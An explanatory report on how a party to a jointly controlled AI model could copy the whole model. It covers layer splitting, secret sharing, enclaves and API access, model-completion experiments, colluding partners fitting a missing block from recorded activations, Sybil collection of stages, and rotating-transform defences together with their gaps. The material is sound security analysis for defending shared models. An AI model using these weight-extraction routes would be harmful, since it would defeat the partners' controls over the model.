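# Preventing a Party to a Shared AI Model from Copying the Whole Model

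## What is a shared model, and how could one party copy it?

A shared AI model is a model that several organisations build or run together, under an arrangement meant to keep any one of them from using it alone. One party may hold a piece of the model, another may own the machines that run it, and a third may only have the right to send it questions. If a party assembles a working copy from what it has, it can use the model without the others' agreement, which in practice ends the arrangement.

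A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns a text into a prediction of the next word. The numbers by which the network multiplies are its weights, and they are most of what there is to copy. Large models have many billions of them. The weights are arranged in layers that work one after another. The first layer takes in the text as rows of numbers, transforms them and passes the result to the second, and so on up to the last. These intermediate results are called activations. Activations change with each input, but the weights stay fixed after training. The layout of the layers is the architecture, which together with the weights determines what the model does. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer.

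Training finds the weights. The developer's computers start from random values, run a passage of text forward through the layers, compare the predicted word with the real one, and work backwards to calculate how a small change in each weight would reduce the error. The results of this backward pass are called gradients. Developers repeat this cycle over enormous amounts of text, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models. Inference, the use of the finished model, needs only the forward pass and costs far less per run. Most users access a model through an API (application programming interface). They send text to the operator's servers and get text back, while the weights stay on those servers.

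### Why parties share control

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) asked whether two or more parties could train a model jointly so that each must consent to every forward and backward pass. They called this arrangement shared model governance. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define it in much the same way: several parties control training or inference, which can go ahead only if all of them agree. Each party can therefore veto any use of the model, which is more control than the vote on policy it would have in an ordinary joint venture.

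Cost is one reason to accept such a bargain. Reuel and colleagues imagine actors who invest jointly in one model, although each has its own requirements for how to train it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) advises a group of countries it calls "bridge powers" to share infrastructure, including pooled pre-training (the long first stage of training), and to pursue research that does not require matching the scale available elsewhere.

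Distrust is another reason to split a model between parties. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that describes itself as work in progress, sketches a treaty organisation to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. To stop it from taking over once the model exists, the note proposes, "if technically feasible", encrypting the weights and giving parts of them to each of nine founding members, who could decrypt them only if two-thirds agreed.

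A third motive is income. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, describes networks in which many people lend computers to a training run and receive partial ownership of the model. Long argues that after training, anyone with a full copy could run the model more cheaply in one data centre than the scattered network could. Customers would move to the cheaper service, the ownership would be worth little, and contributors who foresaw this would not join.

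Anyone who obtains the weights can also remove safeguards and pass the model on without them, because many safeguards are in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out.

### Four arrangements

Suppose four institutions, A, B, C and D, train a 32-layer transformer together. A holds layers 1 to 8, B holds layers 9 to 16, C holds layers 17 to 24 and D holds layers 25 to 32. A also keeps the table that turns words into numbers, and D keeps the final matrix that turns the last activations into probabilities for the next word. When someone queries the model, A runs its layers and sends the resulting activations to B. B and C do the same in turn, and D produces the answer. During training, gradients travel back from D to A. Each institution may query the finished model, but running it requires all four, so any of them can stop it by switching off its machines.

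In model splitting, each party holds only some of the model's layers. Martic and colleagues (2018) first described it for two parties, one with the first layer and the other with the rest. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a network of untrusted participants, each holding a consecutive block of layers. It cites Node0, a public training run in 2025 that worked this way over the internet. The proposed network keeps several replicas of every block so that nothing is lost when a participant drops out. This makes sense for an open network, but it also means that no single participant can veto the model's use. The design protects the participants' joint income but does not provide for individual consent in the sense that Martic and colleagues described.

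Another arrangement uses secret sharing, which splits each weight into random-looking shares, one per party, that are useless alone. Suppose a weight is coded as 7 and the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. Parties A to D could receive 12, 85, 40 and 70, which add up to 207 and so give 7. Any three of these shares are compatible with every possible value of the weight, so recovering it takes all four. Other schemes set a lower threshold. In the version that *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) applies to data from industrial plants, any k shares rebuild the secret and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) calculates directly on the shares, so the parties can run a model that none of them has in readable form.

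In *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026), the model's provider secret-shares the weights, the user secret-shares the question, and each cloud server handles only random shares during inference. *SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) also splits a transformer's computation among several service providers. Both systems hide one owner's model from hired servers, but co-owners could use the same method by acting as the servers themselves. Forethought's plan instead protects a model in storage, so once six of the nine founding members agree to decrypt it, somebody has all the weights unencrypted.

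Sealed hardware keeps the model whole but is meant to prevent the machine's operator from seeing it. An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which program the enclave is running, so a remote party can check the program before sending anything secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them on the model. The enclave certified that it had run only code that both sides had approved, and the evaluation took under two hours. The design kept the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the institute. However, the trial put no secrets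 at risk, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions came from a public dataset. Beers and Toner expect the method to need significant engineering work before it can handle the largest models.

An operator who cannot read an enclave's contents may still learn about them from the machine's timing, power use, radiation or memory traffic. Such an unintended source of information is called a side channel. The software and hardware around the enclave are also a risk. According to *AI Security Priorities*, even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights.

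The last arrangement is query access alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied states and offers two ways to distribute the finished model. Users in participating countries could query it directly through an API, or a licensed entity in each country could receive the model and run its own API. In the second case, the entity already has the whole model. Forethought would give cheap but restricted API access to outside countries that agree not to train frontier models.

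Strictly speaking, query access shares no control, since the operator makes the decisions alone, and this gives the other party a reason to want a copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) distinguishes between depending on a service that foreigners operate and having a model that a country can run itself. A state with only an API account is in the first position. It could try to reach the second through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

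Collusion, the pooling of shares or observations against the rules, changes a party's position to a very different degree in each case:

| Arrangement | What a party holds | What it sees while the model runs | What it gains by collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split layers | The actual weights of its own layers | Activations that enter and leave its layers; in training, gradients too | Its partners' layers, and the whole model if every partner joins |
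| Cryptographic shares | A random-looking fragment of every weight | More random-looking fragments, and any output the parties agreed to reveal | In principle nothing below the threshold, and every weight once the group reaches it |
| Sealed hardware run by one party | The machine, with the weights locked inside | Encrypted data, and whatever leaks through timing, power use or memory traffic | From a user: known inputs to match with its measurements. From the other approvers: consent to a program that releases the weights |
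| Query access only | An account, and no weights | Its own questions and the answers | Other users' answers, and a way round limits on each account |

When a model's layers are split among parties, the number of layers each party holds understates what colluding parties could copy. If A and C collude, A knows the activations that go into B's block and C knows the ones that come out. They don't have B's weights, but they could use this complete record of the block's inputs and outputs to train a substitute. The four arrangements can also overlap. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a single scientific institution can be collaborator, infrastructure operator, model consumer and audit authority at once. For example, A holds layers and queries the model, and if it also hosts machines for the others, it can take measurements.

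### What counts as a copy

The most literal copy of a model is its exact set of weights. A thief could get these by downloading the file, or four institutions that each hold some of the layers could collude and combine them.

A copier doesn't need the original weights, though, because a model with different weights can behave identically on all inputs. If the last matrix in A's block is V and the first matrix in B's block is U, with only multiplication between them, then doubling every number in V and halving every number in U leaves the model's answers unchanged. More generally, V and U can be replaced by VT and T⁻¹U for any invertible matrix T, since (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU. Long and colleagues build their defence on this fact. Exact extraction, which calculates a model's weights from its answers, therefore counts as complete when it recovers the weights up to changes of this sort. Identical behaviour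 is hard to establish from outside, because even a test on a million inputs cannot prove that there is no difference.

Most copiers would settle for a model that writes code or answers medical questions about as well as the original, even if it has a different size or architecture, words its answers differently, or makes different mistakes. Distillation aims to produce such a model. A company that wants to sell a rival service doesn't need a faithful replica, though someone who wants to predict how the original will respond to a particular input does. This difference matters for defence because secret sharing and enclaves hide the weights but not the answers that users are entitled to receive. An arrangement could therefore protect every weight, and the model could still lose most of its commercial value to copying through its API.

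### What a copy costs

Economists call a good excludable to the extent that its seller can deny it to people who do not pay. Long and colleagues measure this with the excludability ratio, C(M′)/C(M), where C(M) is the cost of training the original model M, and C(M′) is the cost at which a party can obtain a model M′ that performs equally well, within an agreed tolerance. If training cost 100 units and copying costs 40, the ratio is 0.4. Someone who retrains the model from public code and data, with no help from the original, pays the full training cost, so the ratio is 1. If a party takes all the weights, the ratio is near 0.

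Long and colleagues include in the copying cost whatever a participant spends on taking part. This hardly matters in a network of many small contributors, but it matters a great deal for A to D. If each paid a quarter of the training bill, A's ratio could never fall below 0.25, even if B, C and D left their layers unprotected. For a handful of large partners, it is more sensible to count only what a party spends beyond its agreed contribution.

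How high the ratio must be depends on who is copying. Long's 2024 essay set the bar at 1 or above, so that extracting a usable model would cost at least as much as training one from scratch. The 2026 paper accepts a lower bar. It reports a ratio of about 0.6 for a copier who has collected every layer in versions that do not fit together, and judges that anything over 0.1 is very likely beyond an individual attacker or coalition. That seems right for anonymous volunteers, but a partner the size of institution A could afford ratios that would deter a volunteer. At 0.1, institution A would pay 10 units for a model of its own, having already put 25 into the shared one. At 0.4, two colluding institutions would pay 20 each.

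Measured ratios also tend to overstate how hard copying is, because the definition assumes the best possible attack and experimenters cannot be sure they have tried it. Martic and colleagues, who used a similar measure for the effort of retraining missing layers, called their own results upper bounds and thought much faster methods were likely. The tolerance also matters, because a copier who accepts nine-tenths of the original's ability may need much less effort than the ratio suggests.

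The ratio does not include the cost of running the copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, its large model with public weights. Institution A already has machines for eight layers and would need roughly four times as many to serve all 32 at the same speed.

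## How hard is it to rebuild a model from some of its layers?

Model splitting adds little overhead to running a model. The parties do the same calculations a single owner would, and the extra work is mainly sending activations and gradients to each other. However, splitting doesn't mathematically guarantee that a party can't rebuild the whole model. A party that holds most of the layers can replace the missing ones with random numbers and retrain the model, so the split protects the model only to the extent that this retraining is expensive.

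### One training step with two parties

In the two-party case that Martic and colleagues describe, Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest. Alice runs an input through her layer and sends the activations to Bob, who completes the forward pass, calculates the error and runs the backward pass through his layers. He then sends Alice the gradients for those activations, and she uses them to adjust her layer. They don't send each other any weights, and neither can complete a training step alone.

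To test how much security this gives, the paper assumes that the attacker has everything, including all the training data, except the other party's weights. The model completion problem, as the paper calls it, is how much training the attacker then needs to restore the model's original performance.

The answer is a ratio of two costs, which the paper counts in training steps:

MC-hardness(α) = inf over T′ of E[C′(T′, ℓ_α) / C(T, ℓ_α)]

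Here ℓ_α is a target level of loss, which measures a model's errors. C is the cost at which the original training method T first reached that level, and C′ is the cost at which a retraining method T′ reaches it from the surviving layers. E is the average over random variation between runs, and "inf" (infimum) means that the formula uses the cheapest retraining method available. Hardness is therefore the expected cost of retraining with that method, as a fraction of the original cost. It cannot exceed 1, because training from scratch is always an option.

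The number α is the share of the original model's performance that the copier wants to recover. At α = 1, the target is the original model's best loss. At α = 0.8, the target is 80 per cent of the way from an untrained model's loss to that best loss. The denominator of the hardness ratio also changes with the target. If a training run makes 80 per cent of its eventual progress in the first third of its steps, a hardness of 0.1 at that level means that rebuilding the model takes a thirtieth of the compute used for the full training run.

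### The 2018 experiments

The experimenters trained five systems, reset one part of each to random values and retrained. AlexNet, with 8 layers, and ResNet50, with 50, are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other three were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. A3C and Rainbow played Atari video games, and IMPALA performed tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds.

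The table gives the range of median hardness across the parts that the experimenters reset, when they retrained the whole network afterwards.

| System | Full recovery (α = 1) | Half the progress (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.39–0.44 | 0.06–0.18 |
| ResNet50 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.02–0.09 |
| A3C | 0.11–0.92 | 0.07–1.00 |
| Rainbow, without the old agent's experience | 0.70–0.71 | 0.49–0.58 |
| Rainbow, with the old agent's experience | 0.39–0.52 | 0.25–0.34 |
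| IMPALA | 0.39–0.51 | 0.28–0.62 |

Full recovery took about 40 per cent as much training as the original model in many settings. Partial recovery took much less training for the image classifiers, but it saved little or nothing for IMPALA.

The experimenters also tried freezing the surviving layers and training only the replacement. For the image classifiers, this never restored full performance with less compute than training from scratch, because the old layers had to adapt to the new one. ResNet50 did get 90 per cent of the way back with its old layers frozen, and for most of the replaced parts this took less compute than retraining the whole model.

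The number of missing weights made little difference to hardness. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 weights and its largest has almost 17 million, yet median hardness was 0.39 for the first layer and 0.41 for the largest. Martic and colleagues also built a small AlexNet with 7.5 million weights and a large one with 55 million, and found no significant difference in hardness. If information were spread evenly over a network's weights, hardness would rise in proportion to the number missing. The results suggest that a layer's type and position matter more. Four institutions that each hold a quarter of the weights therefore can't assume that their shares protect the model equally.

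A layer's position had the largest effect in A3C, where the hardness of full recovery fell from 0.92 for the first layer to 0.11 for one of the two outputs. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so random weights in the first layer make all later activations meaningless. The gradients in the upper layers may then point the wrong way and spoil weights that were still good. Freezing the upper layers helped in this case, lowering the hardness for the first layer to 0.66.

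ResNet50 was easier to complete up to 80 per cent recovery, probably because it is a residual network. In such a network, skip connections carry activations past each group of layers, and the group adds its result to them instead of replacing them. If one group contains random numbers, some of the earlier signal still gets through. The paper suggests that residual networks also spread simple and complex features over many layers, so no single layer is indispensable.

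The reinforcement-learning agents were harder to complete because they produce their own training data. An agent that plays well reaches the later parts of a game and learns from them. With one layer reset, it plays badly, stops reaching those parts and has to discover them again. Rainbow keeps its last million moves in a replay buffer. When the attacker started with the trained agent's buffer, the hardness of restoring the second layer fell from 0.70 to 0.39, about the same as for an image classifier. A partner who kept logs of the finished agent's play would therefore find the model much easier to complete than one who held only the layers.

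All these tests removed whole layers. A partnership could instead split every layer, giving each party some of its weights, but Martic and colleagues expect such a model to be easier to complete. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random parts of every layer, so networks learn to work without them.

### Why 40 per cent is an upper bound

The measured figures depend on how widely the experimenters searched for a fast retraining method, and they tried only a few. They tested retraining everything and freezing the old layers. They also tested larger replacement layers and different random starting values, but only on A3C, and neither helped.

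The published training settings give reason to doubt the figure of 0.4 for AlexNet. During training, developers reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, on a fixed schedule, and performance often jumps when they do. The first reduction came after 60,000 batches of images in AlexNet's original training and after 30,000 in retraining. The hardness at 90 per cent recovery was 0.5 for every layer, exactly the ratio of those two numbers. The second reduction in retraining came after 45,000 batches. If the original reached its best result after about 115,000 of its 120,000 batches, the ratio of these two numbers is 0.39, close to the reported 0.4. The experiment probably measured the schedule as much as the difficulty of replacing a layer, and an attacker who lowered the learning rate sooner might have finished sooner. The schedule could also explain why layers of such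 different sizes gave almost the same result.

Martic and colleagues did not give their attacker activations from earlier runs or the ability to insert its own examples into the joint training, though they mention that a real partner might have these further advantages.

Since a computer can evaluate the formula in their definition automatically, designers could also use it to search for architectures that are hard to complete. Each candidate would need one training run and several retraining runs, so such a search is realistic only for small models. The partners would then have to trust that the result carried over to the large one.

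### Hidden layers in language models

Transformers are residual networks, since each layer adds its result to the activations passing through. The 2018 results therefore suggest that a language model with one missing block could be at least partly restored with fairly little computation. But partial recovery is less useful for a language model than for an image classifier. The classifiers' loss was the share of wrong answers, so 90 per cent of the progress gives about 90 per cent of the accuracy. A language model's loss is usually the logarithm of the number of words it is effectively choosing among. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words starts at a loss of 10.8. Suppose training reduces it to 3.3, which corresponds to 27 words. At 90 per cent of that progress, the loss is 4.05, which corresponds to 57 words, and the model is clearly worse.

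The best direct evidence comes from *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which considers a vendor who installs a language model on a customer's own machines but keeps a few layers in secure hardware. The customer can read all the other weights, knows the architecture of the hidden layers and can query the model freely. Several colluding institutions that lack one partner's layers would be in roughly the same position.

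The researchers replaced the hidden layers with random ones and trained the resulting copy on about 51,000 examples to reproduce the original model's answers. They compared the copy's scores with the original's on sixteen benchmarks. When only the last layer was hidden, the copies averaged 74 to 89 per cent of the original scores, depending on the model. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 regained 97 per cent of its score on a broad multiple-choice exam, 80 per cent on school mathematics and 59 per cent on programming.

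When the first layer or the first few layers were missing, the copies reached only 22 to 25 per cent of the original model's score. That is no better than when the attacker had no weights at all, although the vendor hid at most 6.25 per cent of the parameters. Even these figures overstate the copies' ability. They scored practically zero on programming, mathematics and factual recall, and their remaining points came largely from multiple-choice tests, where some guesses are right by chance. On a two-choice test of everyday physics, for example, the Llama copy kept 63 per cent of the original score, which is what random guessing would achieve if the original scored 80 per cent.

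Recovery depended heavily on which layer was missing. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers like the model of institutions A to D, the researchers hid one layer at a time. Recovery stayed near 20 per cent for layers up to about the fourteenth and was higher for later ones. By this measure, A's layers and most of B's would be harder to replace than C's and D's. But each institution holds eight layers, and eight are presumably harder for a copier to replace than one. The pattern also varied between models. In Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, only the very first layers gave strong protection, and in a model with 350 million parameters the middle layers protected best.

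Huang and colleagues support the advantage of early layers with a theorem about a simplified, infinitely deep transformer. If the replaced layer lies before a certain depth, the differences between words disappear by the end of the network and the output carries almost no information, which explains why early errors can be so destructive. But the theorem applies however close the replacement weights are to the originals, so a partner cannot use it to work out how much training would be enough in a real model.

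These results do not necessarily contradict the 2018 finding that position matters little in a residual network, because the two experiments measured different things. Martic and colleagues measured how much training it took to reach a fixed level of performance, up to the full amount used for the original model. Huang and colleagues used a small, fixed amount of training and measured how much performance came back. Increasing their data to 500,000 examples raised recovery from 86.5 to 96.9 per cent with the last layer missing, but only from 25.3 to 25.8 per cent with the early part missing. At 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, however, 500,000 examples come to only 250 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the two trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2. The experiment therefore shows that a customer with a modest budget cannot replace the early layers, but it is little evidence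 about whether an institution that can afford a tenth of the original training run could do so.

The paper's method for choosing which layers to hide has the same limit. It resets the candidate layers to random values and measures the loss before any retraining. In four models with more than a billion parameters, the results of this quick test correlated with the attackers' success at between −0.92 and −0.98. The method relies on the argument that a small training set barely changes a large model's weights, so the starting point mostly determines the result. That argument doesn't cover a copier with enough data to change the weights substantially.

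Neither experiment measures how much training it would take to fully restore a large language model that has lost a block of layers. Long and colleagues' ratio of about 0.6 comes from a language model with no layers missing. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) tests something closer to model completion, but on image classifiers. Its attackers recovered some lower layers by measuring power use, reset the others and retrained on up to 50,000 labelled images. Some copies came within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The more original layers a copy contained, the more often images designed to fool it also fooled the original. The recovered layers therefore made the copy more faithful, which would help someone predict or attack the original. The experiment does not show how much training these layers saved, because a classifier of this kind can learn from 50,000 images without any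 stolen layers.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that an outsider could calculate a language model's last matrix from API answers, so a party that lacks this matrix may not need to retrain it. Reuel and colleagues still listed shared model governance as an open problem in 2025.

### When a party sees both sides of the missing block

So far the copier has had to judge its replacement layers by the whole model's final output. If B and D collude against C, they can instead use their record of what enters and leaves C's block, layers 17 to 24. B could do this alone if it hosted D's machines. The copier would train a replacement block g to minimise the sum of ‖g(x) − y‖² over all the recorded pairs, where x is the input to C's block and y is the output.

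The recorded activations give B far more information per token than ordinary training, which compares the model's prediction with one correct next word. If the activations are 8,192 numbers wide, each recorded token gives B 8,192 target values, and they apply directly to the missing block without passing through D's layers first. If the block were a single matrix W, B could solve for it without any training. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs as the rows of Y, Y = XW, so 8,192 linearly independent inputs would determine W exactly. A block of transformer layers is not linear, so B has to approximate it by training.

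B and D would learn still more during the joint training run, because they would also see the gradients on both sides of C's block, which show how the block's output responds to small changes in its input. But C's weights keep changing until training ends, so records from early in the run don't match the finished block. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and every user's query adds to the record without extra computation. At two bytes per number, recording the block's inputs and outputs for a billion tokens would take about 33 terabytes, a trivial amount for an institution that trains large models.

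B can observe both the inputs and outputs of some of A's layers without an accomplice, because it may query the finished model with a text of its choice and record the activations that arrive from A. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of attack by training the replacement on the hidden part's own outputs. On the larger Llama 2, it recovered 22 per cent when the early layers were missing and 77 per cent when the last one was. Training on the model's final answers gave almost the same figures, so the richer information brought no visible advantage with 51,000 examples. An early block must be accurate enough for every later layer to work with its output, and that evidently takes more examples. A partner who records billions of tokens might do much better, but that remains to be shown.

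Most research on eavesdropping in split models concerns the users' text. In split learning, a client runs the first layers on its own device and a server runs the rest, so the server sees activations that the client may regard as private. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reconstructs the text one token at a time by searching for the input that would produce the observed activations. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), one such attack on GPT-2 recovered every token of template-based clinical notes, 65 per cent of computer code and 63 per cent of Wikipedia text. These attacks recover data rather than weights, and the first requires the weights of the layers that produced the activations. They could still help someone copy a model, because the model completion problem assumes that the attacker has the training data. If A alone supplied confidential text for the joint run, and A's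 layers stayed close to those of a public model, B might recover some of that text and use it for retraining.

The compute needed to copy the model also depends on how many partners collude. Suppose a hypothetical training run took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and each of the four institutions contributed 0.75 × 10²⁵. If A, B and D collude and the hardness of replacing C's block is 0.4, restoring the model takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 0.4 × 10²⁵ each. Each would use about half as much compute again as it had already contributed, and would no longer need C's consent. If A acts alone, it lacks 24 of the 32 layers, a much larger gap than any in the 2018 experiments, and the hardness of replacing them could be close to 1.

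Direct fitting might further reduce the computation the colluders need. C's block makes up a quarter of the layers, so training a replacement for it alone takes about a quarter of the computation per token. If the colluders needed as many tokens as the original run, they would use about 0.75 × 10²⁵ operations. With a tenth of the tokens, they would use 0.075 × 10²⁵, or 2.5 per cent of the original run's computation. The one-tenth figure is an assumption that the partners would have to test on a smaller model before relying on the split.

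## Can changing the weights over time stop a party from collecting every layer?

Institutions A to D each keep the same layers throughout the partnership. In an open network, where anyone can lend a computer, a participant can hold one block of layers, leave, rejoin under a new name and receive a different block. If it saves a copy each time, it may eventually collect the whole model without retraining anything.

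### Collecting a model piece by piece

Long calls this kind of open training Protocol Learning. Contributors receive transferable credentials that give them partial ownership of the model, and nobody can query the finished model without one. Most decentralised training couldn't protect the credentials' value because it uses data parallelism, which gives every participant a complete copy of the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* names Pluralis Research, where Long works, as a notable exception.

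*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public Pluralis run that shows how much turnover in machines such a network has to tolerate. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The model was split into seven stages, or blocks of consecutive layers, and each machine held one stage. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. A central program assigned each newcomer to a stage that was short of computing power, and the newcomer downloaded a recent copy of that stage's weights.

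Long and colleagues estimate how quickly an attacker could obtain every stage through a Sybil attack, which is the use of many false identities. Let S be the number of stages, R the number of replicas of each stage, p the fraction of machines the attacker controls, and T the number of time steps during which it takes part. If the network assigns machines at random, the attacker holds on average pR replicas of each stage at each step. The chance that it has held every stage at least once is approximately (pRT)^S.

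This approximation works only while pRT is well below 1. The exact formula is [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S. For p = 0.01, R = 10 and S = 16, it gives a probability of 0.07 per cent after 10 steps and 99.9 per cent after 100. A network that did not make switching between stages difficult would therefore quickly lose its model to someone with one machine in a hundred.

### Making old pieces useless

Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs) let an attacker collect the pieces but are designed so that pieces from different times don't fit together. Suppose one machine's stage ends by multiplying its activations by a matrix V, and the next machine's stage begins by multiplying them by U. The first machine generates a random invertible matrix T and sends it, with its inverse, to the second. The first machine then replaces V with VT, the second replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. The two changes cancel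 out, so the model's answers stay the same. At the next time step, the machines repeat this with a new T, without undoing the earlier change.

The 2×2 example below shows the effect, with semicolons separating matrix rows. The transform is T₁ = [0 1; −1 0] at moment 1 and T₂ = [0 1; 1 0] at moment 2.

| Pieces combined | Earlier stage | Later stage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from moment 0 | [1 2; 0 1] | [2 0; 1 1] | [4 2; 1 1] |
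| Both from moment 1 | [−2 1; −1 0] | [−1 −1; 2 0] | [4 2; 1 1] |
| Both from moment 2 | [1 −2; 0 −1] | [2 0; −1 −1] | [4 2; 1 1] |
| Earlier stage from moment 0, later stage from moment 2 | [1 2; 0 1] | [2 0; −1 −1] | [0 −2; −1 −1] |

For the input (1, 1), every matching pair gives (5, 3), but the mismatched pair gives (−1, −3). To repair the mismatched pair, the attacker needs the product of all the transforms between the two moments, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. In this example, it is T₁T₂ = [1 0; 0 −1]. An attacker who joined the later stage at moment 2 would have seen T₂ but not T₁.

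An attacker can guess a 2×2 transform but not one as large as a real model's. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, each transform has 2,048 rows and columns, or more than four million numbers. But if the two pieces come from consecutive time steps, the attacker has seen the only transform between them. The network therefore makes newcomers wait two time steps before they receive a stage.

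### Normalisation layers and skip connections

A transformer has other operations besides matrix multiplications, so the method needs two additions. Many models apply RMSNorm before each main operation, which divides a row of activations by its root mean square and then multiplies each number by its own learned factor. A transform can change the root mean square. It also mixes the numbers, so the learned factors would no longer apply to the right ones.

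Long and colleagues move the learned factors into the next weight matrix, where the inverse transform can act on them too. They also calculate the root mean square from xQ instead of from the activations x. Q starts as a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a row of numbers without changing its length. When x becomes xT, Q becomes T⁻¹Q, so their product is still xQ and the layer divides by the same number as before.

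Skip connections also need adjusting. Activations that pass through the layers come out with the outgoing transform, but those that skip the layers still have the incoming one, so adding the two would produce nonsense. The UPM therefore puts a matrix on the skip connection and updates it at each time step by undoing the new incoming transform and applying the new outgoing one.

This matrix depends on the transforms at both ends of a stage, so it links the two. In a network without skip connections, an attacker could match the end of one stage with the start of the next at one time, and match another pair of neighbours months later. Long and colleagues call this partial incompatibility. A transformer has full incompatibility, so by their reasoning the attacker must collect all the stages within three consecutive time steps. The attacker can then convert pieces from the first and third steps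 to match those from the second.

### The chance of collecting a matching set

With full incompatibility, the attacker's probability of success is approximately (T − 2)(3pR)^S. There are T − 2 periods of three consecutive steps, and 3pR is the average number of replicas of a given stage that the attacker holds during one of them.

With p = 0.01, R = 10, S = 16 and T = 1,000,000 (nearly a year if the transforms change every 30 seconds), 3pR is 0.3 and 0.3¹⁶ is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying by 999,998 gives 0.0043, or about 0.4 per cent. Without the approximation, the same model gives about 0.04 per cent.

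Doubling the replicas to 20 makes the network more robust, but it also gives the attacker twice as many chances at each stage. The approximate formula now gives 282, which is impossible for a probability, so it offers no assurance. Without the approximation, the formula gives a probability of about 96 per cent. Twenty is within the range of 3 to 100 replicas that Long and colleagues expect networks to have. They consider 3pR safe below about 0.2, which allows only six replicas at p = 0.01.

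The number of stages matters just as much. Avraham and colleagues' run had seven stages. With that many, p = 0.01 and R = 10, success within a million steps would be almost certain.

### What the transforms cost

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 successive transforms to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, and to Llama 3.2 1B. In 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity (the number of words a model is effectively choosing among) changed by less than 0.01. In the 16-bit formats that operators often use to save memory, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. Long and colleagues solved this by keeping a high-precision copy on disk, transforming that copy, and rounding the result for use.

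At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days, and a million cover about a year. The paper's error bound for orthogonal transforms grows in proportion to their number. By that bound, going from 10,000 transforms to a million would raise the error in the high-precision copy from roughly one part in a million to one in ten thousand, so a year of operation looks feasible.

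Running Llama 3.2 1B with a transform every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to response time, 0.1 per cent to network traffic and 10 per cent to graphics-card memory. Long and colleagues measured this in simulations on a single machine, so delays on a real network could differ.

Transforms are harder to combine with training because the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) stores information about past gradients, which must be transformed too. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, stores averages of squared gradients, which cannot be converted because squaring removes the signs. Long and colleagues used another optimizer, Muon, which avoids the problem. On three sizes of GPT-2, orthogonal transforms kept the final loss within 0.01 of ordinary training and added 1.6 per cent to training time. Transforms that also stretched the activations made training worse unless the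 stretching was very slight.

### Repairing the joins by training

An attacker who has collected every layer, but from different moments, can still try to repair the model by further training. This differs from model completion because no layer is missing. Long and colleagues tested this by taking each layer of Llama 3.2 1B from a different moment. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. Reaching 17 took at least 80 per cent of a 20-billion-token training run.

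The attackers varied the learning rate but otherwise used standard retraining, which adjusts all of the model's roughly 1.2 billion weights. Yet the layers were intact, and the only unknowns were the 15 bridge matrices between them, which contain about 63 million numbers, a twentieth of the model. Long and colleagues don't report an attack that freezes the layers and trains only the bridges, which seems the obvious one to try. They also give results only for a model with a mismatch at every layer boundary. An attacker who had collected several neighbouring stages at once would have fewer mismatches to repair. The 60 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much retraining a well-designed attack would need. The model is also far smaller than one that several institutions would need to pool resources to train.

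### Learning the transforms

The probability estimate assumes that participants delete each transform after use, but nobody can check that they do. Long and colleagues recommend that a machine stay at its assigned stage, to stop it from moving through the model. But the longer it stays, the more consecutive transforms it can record. With an unbroken record, it can match its own stage and its neighbours' across any two moments in that period.

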